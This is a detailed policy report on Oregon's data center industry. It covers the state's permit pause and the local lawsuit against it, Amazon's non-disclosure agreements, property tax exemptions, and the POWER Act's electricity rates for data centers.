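The $1.2 billion investment figure is believable. It would pay for about two average-sized data center buildings at the price per square foot that Rowan expected for its Percheron project near Boardman. The petition describes the investment as "actively being negotiated", so at least some of the deals were not final. Two weeks earlier, Udinmwen had said that $5 billion in private funding was under threat, more than four times as much. The two figures may cover different projects, but without a list of projects nobody can tell which better reflects how much investment the pause is holding up.

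### Doubts among residents

Few people attended the October 20 council meeting. Two residents raised concerns about data centers and a third supported the declaration. Umatilla resident Mary Cahill wondered whether the town depended too much on the industry's money. She agreed that a town has to grow, but told the council she was concerned about "how much money we've been spending". City staff presented data centers as a source of revenue rather than an expense.

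Both can be right, because data centers bring in money, and a city that expects more of it may commit to parks, streets and buildings that it would struggle to afford without them. Cahill worries about those commitments. The emergency declaration gave her some support, since it showed that a pause of less than nine months could upset the city's plans, even if the pause did not threaten the current budget.

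In an October 2022 agenda, the City of Umatilla (2022) said it had partnered with Amazon for more than a decade. Staff recommended that the council approve a long-term property tax agreement for another Amazon data center, citing a council goal to "strongly support and encourage" development. The council was therefore defending a strategy it had followed for years.

Three speakers are too few to show what most Umatilla residents think. The statewide poll on a temporary ban may not reflect their views either, because their town receives data center money.

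### The petition of November 11

Umatilla County's commissioners voted unanimously to seek legal advice on Kotek's directive, and the county then joined the city in the petition. Northeast Oregon Now reported that one of the commissioners, Dan Dorran, would serve on the Advisory Committee, whose recommendations Kotek gave as a reason for the pause.

The city and county want a judge to order DEQ to resume processing permit applications from data centers. Such an order would not guarantee any company a permit.

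Their attorneys argue that Kotek exceeded her authority. According to OPB, they say she did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule, so the agency must keep considering applications on their merits. They call the pause a "categorical suspension", meaning that DEQ is stopping applications because they are for data centers, without deciding whether each project meets the pollution rules.

The city has a more direct interest in the case than lost revenue. DEQ had planned to issue Umatilla an industrial wastewater permit in 2026. If the pause is holding up that permit, the city is an applicant as well as a government that expects to benefit from other people's projects.

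When OPB reported on the petition on November 18, the city and county were still preparing to go to court, and no judge had ruled.

### The legal case against the pause

OPB did not report which statutes or constitutional provisions the petition cites. The following grounds in Oregon law would support the petition's argument, but the attorneys may not have used them.

When a state agency sets a policy that applies to everyone, it generally has to adopt it as a formal rule, after giving public notice and taking comments. Kotek's letter did not go through that process. An agency can adopt a temporary rule more quickly if it finds that waiting would seriously harm the public interest or the people affected, but the rule can last no more than 180 days. The permit pause lasts 265 days, so one temporary rule could not have covered all of it.

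The Oregon Constitution also allows only the Legislature to authorize the suspension of laws. A judge could find that Kotek suspended the permitting laws for one industry. The state could reply that those laws remain in force and that DEQ is only taking longer to apply them.

Courts can order a state agency to act when it has unlawfully refused to make a decision or unreasonably delayed one. The city and county are asking for something close to that. The court would then have to decide whether DEQ has a good enough reason to stop work on a finished draft permit for several months.

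Kotek's remarks at the September rally about the limits of her authority could help the petitioners. Earlier in 2026, she had also said that current law didn't allow a statewide ban, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses*. These remarks don't decide the case, because a governor can be wrong about the limits of her power, but the state's lawyers would have to explain what had changed.

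The emergency of January 2025 is also awkward for Kotek, because she used her formal emergency powers then to relax one DEQ permit, but used a letter in October 2026 to stop work on many permits.

### The legal case for the pause

The state had not publicly answered the petition by November 18, and DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow declined to comment on it. The closest thing to an answer came in October, before the city and county filed, when Kotek's office told OPB that the governor had directed DEQ to pause certain permits "within the agency's administrative authority".

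That wording, which may have been deliberate, relies on DEQ's power to manage its own work, not on any power of the governor to change the law. The Environmental Quality Commission, a five-member board that the governor appoints, adopts DEQ's rules and hires its director. Kotek did not need the commission to change a rule if the director, Leah Feldon, could lawfully postpone the permits herself.

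The state could build a stronger case on the constitution, which gives the governor the chief executive power. Governors routinely tell agencies what to work on first, and an agency with limited staff can't process every application at once. The state could add that DEQ has not rejected any application because of the pause, that its staff are still drafting permits, and that the pause has an end date. If no law requires DEQ to issue a permit before July, the state could argue that a company has no right to receive it sooner.

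DEQ's explanation of how the pause works weakens this case. Staff do most of the work on a permit, then stop at public comment because the governor told them to. An agency short of staff might reasonably process data center permits last, but stopping at that stage looks more like a policy decision about an industry than a way of managing the workload.

The city and county therefore appear to have the better argument about how Kotek imposed the pause. They may have more trouble convincing a judge that a temporary delay is serious enough to justify a court order, especially if the case continues into the spring.

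A court win might not help the petitioners for long. Kotek's appointees on the Environmental Quality Commission could try to adopt a 180-day temporary rule with the same effect, which would last until July if it began in early January. The Legislature could also pass a moratorium in its 2027 session, which would remove the objection that Kotek had acted without the Legislature.

### Similar lawsuits

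Kotek has faced this type of challenge before. In February 2025, construction companies and contractor associations sued her over an order requiring union labor on many state projects (VanderHart, 2025, *Contractors sue Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek over executive order requiring union labor*). They too argued that she had overstepped her authority, and they asked the court to freeze the order. But that case was about the terms on which the state hires builders, and a governor usually has more freedom to set those terms than to decide whether an agency will review permits for private projects. The comparison is therefore of limited help to either side.

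In other states, the plaintiffs have usually been developers suing local governments. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's review, describes a company's challenge to a moratorium in Chatham County, North Carolina. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed that its zoning allowed the project. In California, a developer argues that Imperial County adopted an emergency moratorium without the immediate threat that state law requires. Another developer dropped its lawsuit after county commissioners rescinded their moratorium, and received $100,000 for its legal fees.

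In Umatilla, local governments want the data centers and are suing to stop the state from obstructing them. They can't easily use the North Carolina company's argument, which depends on money a developer has already spent. A company with a stalled application could make that argument, but OPB named only the city and county as petitioners.

### Non-disclosure agreements with Amazon

On November 17, Oregon Rural Action announced that nine local governments in Umatilla and Morrow counties, including both petitioners, had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. The agreements, which the group found through public records requests, support at least part of what its policy director, Kaleb Lay, said in August about secrecy in the area.

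The agreements renew automatically every three years, according to the group's press release, as reported by OPB. If either party ends one, it remains in effect for five more years. A city that ended its agreement in November 2026 would have to keep Amazon's information confidential until November 2031, unless Amazon released it sooner, as Verrus did for Salem.

Oregon Rural Action also found a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative told Byron Smith, then Hermiston's city manager, that the company would not provide wastewater data unless the city signed a non-disclosure agreement. This is the most troubling of the group's findings because Hermiston needs to know what is in the water before it can decide whether its treatment plant can handle it. As Kucinski noted, the city, not DEQ, issues the permits for data centers that use its sewer.

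The email is nine years old, concerns one city, and doesn't prove that Hermiston went without the data or that Amazon's wastewater was harmful. Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident quoted in the press release, went further and said Amazon was using the agreements "to hide the answers from the public" about its water use and wastewater. Companies also use such agreements to protect designs and expansion plans from competitors, but that does less to justify withholding basic facts about what goes into a public sewer.

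A non-disclosure agreement doesn't automatically override Oregon's public records law. The city of The Dalles sued *The Oregonian* to keep Google's water use secret. After about a year, the city agreed to release the annual figures for 2012 through 2021 and to provide similar figures on request in the future, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Residents may be able to get similar information about Amazon, but they would need to know what to request and might have to challenge a refusal.

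OPB reported that Amazon has committed to stop using non-disclosure agreements. If the commitment covers only new agreements, it would do little about the nine that Oregon Rural Action found, which remain in effect for five years after cancellation. Amazon could fix that by releasing the local governments from them. The company did not respond to OPB's request for comment before the story appeared.

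Some governments in western Oregon are moving on their own to ban non-disclosure agreements about data centers, which is easier for a government that doesn't already depend on data center revenue. Eugene's city manager, Jenny Haruyama, signed an order on September 16 that bans city employees from signing them (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*). In October, commissioners in surrounding Lane County asked for a policy that could do the same for county staff (Blow, 2026, *County commissioners step toward a ban on data-center nondisclosure agreements*).

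The agreements also weaken Umatilla's public case for lifting the pause. The city and county say that more than $1.2 billion in investment is at risk, but if their agreements cover the negotiations, they may not be free to name the investors or projects. Residents such as Cahill, who want to know how much their town depends on data centers, can't review confidential evidence, although a judge can if it matters to the lawsuit.

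## Property tax breaks for data centers

Local governments in Eastern Oregon get much of their revenue from data centers through fees, because they exempt the buildings and equipment from most property tax. In 2025, data centers in Morrow and Umatilla counties would have owed another $243 million in property tax without the exemptions, and they paid $38 million in fees instead. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many of the companies would have built there without the exemptions.

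### How the exemptions work

Oregon has two programs, enterprise zones and the Strategic Investment Program. Enterprise zones come in a standard version and a long-term version for rural areas. In *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives* (Gorman, 2026), Morrow County's assessor, Mike Gorman, took the Advisory Committee through the process:

1. The company applies before it starts construction. For an enterprise zone, it applies to the zone's sponsor, which can be a city, county, port or tribal government, or several of them together. For the Strategic Investment Program, it applies to the state agency Business Oregon.
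2. The company negotiates fees with the zone's sponsor or, under the Strategic Investment Program, with the local government where it wants to build. If that is a city, the county has no say.
3. The county assessor checks that the company meets the legal requirements.
4. Every year, state or county appraisers value the property as if it were taxable, and the assessor checks the company's jobs and wages. If the company falls short, the assessor ends the exemption and can bill it for earlier years.

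The job requirement is low. A company generally has to create one job or expand its workforce in the zone by 10 percent, whichever is greater, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5* (2026). In long-term rural zones, it must also pay 130 percent of the county's average wage. Companies can also lose an exemption over paperwork. In January 2026, the Oregon Tax Court upheld a $3.42 million bill for a Digital Realty unit that had put claims under two separate approvals on one form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Center's Property Tax Break Denial Affirmed by Oregon Judge* (2026).

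The terms below combine Gorman's account with *State and Local Incentives* (Albertine and Held, 2026), Business Oregon's presentation to the committee.

| | Standard enterprise zone | Long-term rural enterprise zone | Strategic Investment Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length for data centers | 3 years (up to 5 under older approvals) | 7 to 15 years | Up to 15 years |
| What is exempt | All new buildings and equipment | All new buildings and equipment | Everything above a taxable amount of $40 million to $150 million |
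| Required yearly fee | None for the first 3 years | 15 to 30 percent of the exempted tax, for schools | 25 percent of the exempted tax, up to $3.5 million, for local services other than schools |
| Open to new data centers | Not since June 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Local governments can negotiate further payments under the two longer programs. Companies still pay tax on their land.

### What a $1 billion data center would pay

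Gorman's figures imply a tax rate of about 1.70 percent on data centers in Morrow County. At that rate, a company with $1 billion of new buildings and equipment would owe $17 million in the first full year without an exemption. With one, it would owe the following, before any negotiated payments:

| | Standard enterprise zone | Long-term rural enterprise zone | Strategic Investment Program |
|---|---|---|---|
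| Property tax | $0 | $0 | $0.7 million to $2.6 million |
| Required fee | $0 | $2.6 million to $5.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Total paid | $0 | $2.6 million to $5.1 million | $4.2 million to $6.1 million |
| Saving | $17 million | $11.9 million to $14.4 million | $10.9 million to $12.8 million |

The figure for the Strategic Investment Program is a range because the taxable amount depends on the size of the investment. The program's fee is a quarter of the exempted tax, up to a cap of $3.5 million, and it reaches the cap at both ends of the range.

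These savings shrink as the servers lose value, unless the company replaces them with new ones that also qualify. A company that kept its property's value at $1 billion for 15 years in a long-term rural zone would save roughly $180 million to $215 million.

In 2025, data centers paid fees equal to 19 percent of the exempted tax in Morrow County and 12 percent in Umatilla County. Umatilla's share is below the current minimum for a long-term rural zone, probably because of older agreements and the Strategic Investment Program's fee cap.

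### The $450 million estimate

*The Oregonian* estimated in June that data centers would receive at least $450 million in property tax breaks in 2026. In 2023, it had estimated that major technology companies in the state were saving more than $150 million a year, according to *Philomath News*. When legislators asked whether the new figure was accurate, Chris Allanach, head of the nonpartisan Legislative Revenue Office, said, "It's pretty close," and added that his office was still working on its own numbers, *The Corvallis Advocate* reported.

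County records also support the estimate. In her presentation to the committee, *Its Time We Stop Giving Tax Breaks to Data Centers*, Jody Wiser, president of Tax Fairness Oregon, a group that wants to end the breaks, attributed $90 million of the total to Hillsboro and $360 million to The Dalles, Prineville, and Morrow and Umatilla counties. Gorman's figures account for $243 million of the $360 million, which leaves a plausible $117 million for The Dalles and Prineville. The match also suggests that the newspaper added up the exempted taxes in each county without subtracting the fees that companies pay in return.

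| 2025 | Morrow County | Umatilla County |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable property of all kinds | $4.20 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Exempt data center property | $7.25 billion | $7.54 billion |
| Tax on all taxable property | $72.3 million | $140.1 million |
| Tax that data centers didn't have to pay | $123.6 million | $119.7 million |
| Fees that data centers paid | $23.9 million | $14.2 million |

The two counties account for a little over half of the statewide total. Morrow County's exempt data center property is worth 1.7 times as much as all the taxed property in the county.

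Business Oregon's figures add up to only about $305 million. Timing probably explains part of the gap. The agency's figure for standard enterprise zones, $39 million, is much closer to *The Oregonian*'s figure for the previous year ($45 million) than to the newspaper's figure for the current year ($85 million). Business Oregon also reported the cost of the Strategic Investment Program after subtracting some of the money that comes back.

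Megaw (2026), in *Major Oregon Data Center Lawsuit Challenges Hillsboro Tax Breaks Worth Millions*, reported local estimates that the tax breaks in Hillsboro cost $117 million to $125 million a year, which is more than Wiser's figure. Multiplying the $7.2 billion market value of the city's exempt property by a typical tax rate gives about the same amount. But Oregon taxes property on its assessed value, which is often lower than its market value, so Wiser's figure is probably closer.

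### Which services go without the money

An exemption applies only to new property, so it doesn't cut existing budgets, but local services lose the tax that the property would have brought in.

Wiser attributed $150 million of the $450 million to schools. Tricia Mooney, Hermiston's school superintendent, explained to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee that the state gives each district roughly the same amount per student and subtracts what the district raises locally. If Hermiston collects less from data centers, the state pays more. The cost therefore falls on taxpayers across Oregon, or on all of the state's schools if the Legislature doesn't make up the difference, rather than just on schools in Morrow and Umatilla counties.

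This gives local officials a reason to keep the school fee low. Hermiston usually recommends the minimum of 15 percent, Mooney said, because it leaves more room to negotiate payments that stay in the community. A higher fee would mostly save the state money.

Fire, hospital, parks and other local districts have no such backup. The Strategic Investment Program's required fee goes to these districts, but enterprise zone sponsors keep the negotiated payments. A county or district that isn't a sponsor may get nothing unless the sponsors decide to share. Gorman told the committee that the exemptions bring "little or no financial return to taxing districts" while they last. His figures show $38 million in fees in one year, but much of that may have gone to sponsors.

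In Boardman, a nonprofit spends some of the enterprise zone money on projects that residents help choose, including grants for people who move there and buy homes. Torrie Philippi-Griggs, who oversees it, said the county would probably have spent the money on things like general operations, the sheriff and ambulances. The arrangement means data centers pay less toward the services a growing town needs, though residents may well prefer the grants.

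Tax breaks for data centers can also raise homeowners' property taxes. When voters approve a bond, the district has to collect a fixed amount each year, so exempting a large data center leaves other property owners paying a larger share. Some companies agree to cover part of the bond. Philippi-Griggs said one data center company was covering more than 80 percent of a $240 million school bond in Boardman.

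### Jobs, wages and local payments

Estimates of how many people work in Oregon's data centers vary by a factor of almost six:

| Source | Direct jobs | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wirkkala and colleagues | 2,630 | Operators' own on-site staff |
| Business Oregon | 7,600 | Direct jobs, on the agency's own estimate |
| Census Bureau | More than 8,000 | Data centers, web hosting and related fields |
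| PwC | 15,450 | The data center industry, broadly defined |

The Census Bureau figure comes from Axios' *Data center employment booming in Oregon*, and the largest figure comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026). The lowest figure leaves out contractors, but it is the best one for judging the tax breaks, because jobs at a web hosting company's office in Portland don't depend on an exemption for servers in Boardman.

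By that count, the breaks cost about $170,000 a year for each direct job, or about $43,000 if the count includes jobs that suppliers and workers' spending support. Some data centers' breaks cost much more per job. According to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Data Centers Race for Tax Breaks as Hillsboro Applications Surge* (2026), a TikTok data center in Hillsboro gets $5.5 million for 11 jobs, or $500,000 per job, and one belonging to X gets $3.3 million for nine, or about $370,000 per job.

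Data center jobs pay very well. Wirkkala and colleagues found that data center operators provide 1.2 percent of Eastern Oregon's jobs but 4.6 percent of its wages. Across the state, the 3,900 direct construction jobs provide $980 million a year in pay and benefits for as long as companies keep building.

Data centers still pay a lot of property tax despite the exemptions, on land, older buildings and the taxable part of newer ones. In Morrow County they paid about $23 million, or 32 percent of all property tax collected. Google's newest data center in The Dalles brought in $9.8 million in taxes and fees in 2025, nearly double early projections, according to *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally* (Peterson, 2026).

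Exemptions don't always lead to regular taxes later. The computers may be worth little by the time they become taxable, and Gorman said companies often challenge the valuations in court then. A county that did its own appraisal has to pay to defend it.

Prineville's city manager, Steve Forrester, named franchise fees on electricity as a major benefit of the data centers. The city collects $10 million to $12 million a year in these fees, compared with about $30,000 a month before the data centers came. Data centers would generate the fees with or without a property tax break. The fees are therefore a good argument for having data centers, but they support the tax breaks only if the companies wouldn't have come without them.

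### Would the data centers have come anyway?

Data centers in Morrow County pay about $47 million a year in taxes and fees, and would owe about $147 million on the same property without the exemptions. If Oregon had never offered the breaks, local governments would now be collecting more than they do, provided that more than about a third of that property had been built in the county anyway. This calculation leaves out wages and any future tax on property that is now exempt, so supporters of the breaks could reasonably argue that the share would have to be higher for the county to be better off without them.

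The true share is uncertain. Business Oregon told the committee that companies don't disclose how much the incentives matter to them. They have good reason not to, because admitting they would come anyway would make it hard to negotiate an exemption.

Forrester said incentives helped close Prineville's original deals. A Washington State workgroup named tax incentives among the five factors that most influenced developers' decisions there, according to the Washington Department of Revenue (2025). Industry representatives told the workgroup that power came first, because nothing else mattered without it. An evaluation for the State of Georgia concluded that tax incentives were one of several factors, though perhaps not the main one, and that repealing them could make a state look unfriendly to business.

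Wiser thinks companies usually choose a location first and work on their taxes afterward. She pointed out that Washington and California have data centers, although neither state gives them property tax breaks. Amazon, for example, is planning a project near Walla Walla, Washington. Wiser also argued that Oregon would still be the best deal on the West Coast without the breaks because it has no sales tax. By her estimate, the lack of a sales tax has saved Amazon $3 billion on $39.3 billion of investment in Eastern Oregon. At the same rate, the $1 billion data center in the example above would save $76 million, equal to five or six years of the property tax break.

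Oregon's lack of a sales tax is a bigger advantage over California than over most other states. Ellen Harpel, a consultant whose clients include Business Oregon, counted 38 states with tax incentives specifically for data centers, and all 38 offer a sales tax exemption (*Data Center Incentives*, 2026). Washington exempts servers in some counties, although it ended the exemption for replacement equipment in 2026. A company choosing between Oregon and one of these states may gain little from Oregon's lack of a sales tax, so the property tax break could matter more.

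The tax breaks probably mattered more for the first data centers than for the latest ones. When Amazon started building near Boardman, it could have chosen many other rural places with land and cheap power. It now has power lines, fiber-optic cables, trained staff and dozens of buildings there, and it would give up those advantages by putting its next building in another state. Even Forrester, who wants to keep the incentives, said Oregon was now in a stronger position and should ask for more up front.

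### The 2026 law and the "cheap date" remark

At the start of 2026, Kotek was trying to expand enterprise zones. Lawmakers removed data centers from the expansion, and OPB (2026) reported that her office said in March she supported the change because it would "address immediate concerns". Under the resulting law, House Bill 4084, data centers can get a standard exemption for up to three years, while other qualifying businesses can get one for up to 10. The law also paused new approvals for data centers in standard zones for about a year, starting on June 6.

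That pause has very little effect in Eastern Oregon. It covers only the standard zones, which data centers use mostly around Portland. Those zones accounted for about an eighth of the tax breaks in Business Oregon's figures. Companies can still apply for long-term rural zones, which provide most of the breaks in the east. They can also use the Strategic Investment Program, and projects with earlier approvals keep their exemptions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). In June, Business Oregon listed 10 data center projects that had approval for long-term rural exemptions but weren't receiving them yet.

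In early July, Kotek called Oregon a "cheap date" for data centers, though the industry already faced higher electricity rates, VanderHart reported. Kotek's description fits Morrow and Umatilla counties, where companies paid back less than a fifth of the tax they were exempted from. But a law she had signed about four months earlier did not change the cheapest tax deals in those counties. Her later measures didn't change those deals either, because the pauses on state property and permits don't affect taxes.

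### The Hillsboro lawsuit

The June 6 deadline prompted eight companies to file 17 applications for enterprise zone exemptions at 11 sites in Hillsboro. On June 22, the land use group 1000 Friends of Oregon, along with farmers, business owners and education leaders, sued the city and Washington County over the approvals. Megaw reported that the tax relief could last until 2051. A standard exemption lasts five years at most, so the approvals apparently let companies add buildings and equipment over many years and start a new exemption each time.

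The lawsuit is a petition for a writ of review, in which a judge examines whether a local government followed the law in making a decision. According to OPB (2026), the petition says data center developers have been getting tens of millions of dollars a year "without oversight from elected officials". 1000 Friends also argued that, without the tax breaks, the projects would bring new tax money to school districts with budget shortfalls. As in Hermiston, though, most of that money would reduce what the state pays rather than raise the budgets of Hillsboro's schools.

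The complaint about oversight is more promising. According to the Advisory Committee's summary, a zone's sponsor can approve or deny a company's participation, so Hillsboro may have had a decision that its elected council should have made. The city and county can reply that the companies applied before the deadline and that an assessor has to approve any business that meets the legal criteria.

If a judge canceled the approvals, the companies couldn't reapply at least until the pause ended, and they would then qualify for three years of exemption instead of five. The rush shows that companies value the tax breaks, but not that they would have refused to build without them. Even a company that planned to build anyway would have reason to apply, since the exemption could save it millions of dollars.

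### What the Advisory Committee recommended

On December 2, the Advisory Committee recommended halving the tax breaks for future data centers. *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the committee also wanted shorter exemptions, matched to the expected life of the property, so that companies would eventually pay tax on it. The committee would keep some breaks for local governments to use in negotiations. Only the Legislature can make these changes.

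Voters might want Oregon to go further. In a poll by DHM Research, a Portland firm, nearly three-quarters of respondents opposed property tax incentives for any data centers, according to Newsberg (2026). Harpel listed Ohio, Arizona and Illinois among the states that were suspending their incentives, so Oregon would be less likely to lose projects to them if it cut back its own.

Under the committee's plan, the $1 billion data center in a long-term rural zone would pay about $8.5 million in property tax in its first year instead of none. The committee also wants a standard school fee of 30 percent of the full tax, or $5.1 million, although it isn't clear whether the company would pay that on top of the $8.5 million.

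Another recommendation could matter more over time. Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) reported that replacement computers would no longer qualify for a tax break. A company that replaced all its servers after five years would pay full tax on the new ones, even if the building had ten years left on its exemption.

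## Electricity supply and the rates data centers pay

In July 2026, Oregon's Public Utility Commission raised electricity rates for data centers served by Portland General Electric (PGE) by an average of 29 percent and lowered everyone else's slightly. The commission was applying the POWER Act, which the Legislature passed in 2025 to keep data centers from pushing up other customers' bills. The law does not cover Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which supplies Amazon in Eastern Oregon, so households there depend on the cooperative's own rules for that protection.

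### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A utility adds up its yearly costs for power plants, lines, fuel and purchased power, and recovers the total from its customers. Regulators, or the utility's own board if customers own it, decide how much each class of customers pays. A large new user may require new lines and plants, and new power often costs more than the supply a utility already has. If those costs go into the shared total, existing customers pay part of them.

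Suppose a small utility spends $100 million a year to supply one billion kilowatt-hours, and everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then uses another 500 million kilowatt-hours a year. Supplying it costs $75 million a year, of which $30 million pays off new plants and lines.

| | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Other customers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | – | $100 million | 10 cents |
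| Everyone pays the same rate | $58 million | $117 million | 11.7 cents |
| Data center pays its own costs | $75 million | $100 million | 10 cents |
| Data center leaves before the plants and lines are paid off | $0 | $130 million | 13 cents |

With a shared rate, a household that uses 780 kilowatt-hours a month pays $13 more, even though its use has not changed. But a data center can lower bills. If the utility had spare capacity and could supply the data center for $40 million, the shared rate would fall to 9.3 cents.

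Before the POWER Act, PGE's data center customers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and its households paid closer to 20, according to *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). Large users cost less to serve per kilowatt-hour because they take power at high voltage, use it steadily and need few neighborhood lines, so the gap alone doesn't prove a subsidy.

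*POWER Act*, a flyer from the bill's supporters, shows that household rates rose by 7.63 cents between 2015 and 2024, while rates for the class that included data centers rose by 2.08 cents. The difference is smaller in percentage terms, at roughly 60 percent against 35 percent. Still, data centers drove much of PGE's growth from 2019 to 2024, adding as much demand as 162,400 ordinary customers would have, while the utility gained only 24,300 customers.

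The best evidence of cost shifting is PGE's own testimony, cited in the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026). Growing demand had brought in $40.8 million in extra revenue but raised power costs by more. About $12.4 million of the cost was not being charged to the customers whose use had grown. Split equally among PGE's 963,000 customers, that would be about $13 each.

### What the POWER Act requires

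The POWER Act, or House Bill 3546, applies to data centers and cryptocurrency mines that use, or can use, at least 20 megawatts, about half the capacity of an average hyperscale data center. The law covers only customers of Oregon's three investor-owned utilities: PGE, Pacific Power and Idaho Power.

These utilities must put large data centers in a separate customer class. The commission can then charge the class what it costs to serve, or charge an individual data center directly. Each data center must sign a contract for at least 10 years and pay a minimum amount based on its expected use, even if it uses less.

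The commission must also consider whether serving data centers would make it harder to comply with Oregon's 2021 clean energy law. That law requires PGE and Pacific Power to cut emissions from the electricity they sell in the state by 80 percent by 2030 and 100 percent by 2040.

*POWER Act Implementation* (Moser and Stevens, 2026), a presentation by two commission officials to Kotek's Advisory Committee, notes a sunset in 2035. The slide does not make clear whether the whole law expires then or only its requirement for reports to the Legislature. If the whole law expires, some contracts signed under it will run for many years afterward.

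### The rules for PGE

The commission began investigating PGE's charges for large users in March 2025, before the law passed, in a case numbered UM 2377. Its order of May 7, 2026, was the first to apply the POWER Act. For a data center that contracts for 100 megawatts, the main terms are:

| Term | What the data center owes |
|---|---|
| Minimum charge | Payment for at least 90 megawatts of generation and transmission, even if it uses less |
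| Local lines and equipment | The full cost of expanding them to serve it |
| Contract length | 18 years (10 years at 20 megawatts, rising to 30 years at 220) |
| Exit fee | The minimum charges for the rest of the contract, plus the value of local equipment built for it |
| Deposit | Two years of minimum transmission charges, returned by the third year if it uses most of its capacity |
| Penalty for exceeding 100 megawatts | Four times the transmission rate and 1.5 times the generation rate on the excess |
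| Surcharge | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $7 million a year at typical use |

The surcharge applies only to data centers of 100 megawatts or more. It pays for home repairs, energy efficiency and small local energy projects that help low-income customers.

PGE and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wanted a minimum charge of 80 percent. PGE warned that a higher minimum might deter data centers from coming to Oregon. The commission chose 90 percent because PGE's data center customers already used 79 percent of their capacity on average, and the rest would not always be available when other customers needed it.

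The order also changed how PGE divides the cost of new shared plants and lines among customer classes. Each class now pays according to how much it has added to peak demand. Suppose data centers make up 20 percent of a utility's peak demand but 90 percent of its recent growth. If the utility split the cost of a $10 million project by share of peak demand, data centers would pay $2 million. Under the new method, they would pay $9 million. PGE proposed limiting this treatment to three to 10 years, but the commission kept it in place until someone shows that the equipment no longer serves growth.

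The commission has not settled who should pay for two substations in a Hillsboro grid project. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, testified that the substations serve no households, and it wanted large users to pay for them. PGE replied that they serve several kinds of customers but gave no breakdown. The commission told PGE to study who made the project necessary and who benefits from it, and to file the results in its next rate case.

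### The new rates

The new PGE rates took effect on July 8, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026). Data centers that paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would now pay a little over 10. Average rates fell by 1.3 percent for households, 2.1 percent for commercial customers and 1.4 percent for other industrial customers. A typical household saves $1.91 a month.

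Kotek called the decision "a win for Oregonians", according to the Oregon Governor's Office. The benefit to households was small and may not last. PGE has asked to collect another $178.8 million a year from its customers, an average increase of 4.8 percent that would take effect by July 2027. An average increase for households would be almost four times as large as July's cut.

The contract terms could matter more than the immediate savings, because they limit how much other customers will pay for data centers that PGE has yet to connect. In OPB's *Portland General Electric to increase data center rates by 29%* (2026), PGE spokesperson Drew Hanson said the law gave the utility "new tools" to make data centers pay for their growth. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected to some of the terms and asked the commission to reconsider its order. Regulators rejected part of the request,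 and in September CUB expected the group to go to the Oregon Court of Appeals.

### The rules for Pacific Power

The commission approved a similar system for Pacific Power on November 13, to take effect on January 1, 2027. *Oregon Orders Data Centers to Pay Their Own Power Costs* (Megaw, 2026) reports that it also includes contracts of 10 to 30 years, exit fees and the one-cent surcharge on the largest data centers. A data center must have good enough credit or collateral to cover its exit fee, and Pacific Power must recheck this every two years. Without these checks, a company could go bankrupt and leave the fee unpaid.

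Pacific Power will charge each new data center directly for the plants, power and local lines it needs. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (2026) says this approach suits the utility's rural, scattered territory. Data centers will pay for shared transmission lines according to use, so one that uses 50 megawatts of a 100-megawatt line will pay half the line's cost. Oregon CUB's *Agreement Reached on Pacific Power Data Center Protections* warned customers not to expect a rate cut, because the rules mainly affect future data centers and Pacific Power has only a few now.

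These rules matter in Eastern Oregon because Pacific Power will serve Amazon's planned campus at Arlington. They may also affect who pays for a planned transmission line that would run nearly 300 miles between Boardman and Hemingway, Idaho. In 2025 Pacific Power's parent company told the commission that the line would mainly serve one private industrial customer, according to Columbia Riverkeeper. The company did not name the customer, but Columbia Riverkeeper thinks it is probably a data center. If it is, and the new rules cover it, it should pay for most of the capacity it uses.

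### Who sets the rates in Eastern Oregon

The POWER Act does not apply to customer-owned utilities, which supply most of the industry in the east. Moore (2025), in *A Climate Hawk's Guide to Northwest Data Centers*, a report for the Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank, calculated each utility's share of the growth in Oregon's commercial and industrial electricity use from 2013 to 2023:

| Utility | Main data center customers | Share of growth | POWER Act | State clean energy targets |
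|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umatilla Electric Cooperative | Amazon | 44% | No | No |
| Portland General Electric | Hillsboro data centers | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Pacific Power | Meta and Apple in Prineville | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Northern Wasco County People's Utility District | Google in The Dalles | 6% | No | No |

Half of the growth therefore took place at two utilities that the law doesn't cover, and only a quarter at the two where the commission has applied it. The law also covers Idaho Power, which serves part of Oregon's eastern edge, but the commission has not yet written rules for the utility's data centers.

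Umatilla Electric's total load grew 554 percent over the decade. Data centers now account for 80 to 85 percent of it, according to a case study by CoBank, a bank that lends to rural cooperatives. The cooperative's members elect the board that sets its rates.

The cooperative has its own protections against cost shifting. Users with a peak demand above 10 megawatts pay a special rate that passes on what the cooperative spends to buy and transmit their power. If a data center forecasts its use badly, it covers any resulting loss. It also pays a delivery charge based on the size of its transformers and must pay for major equipment up front.

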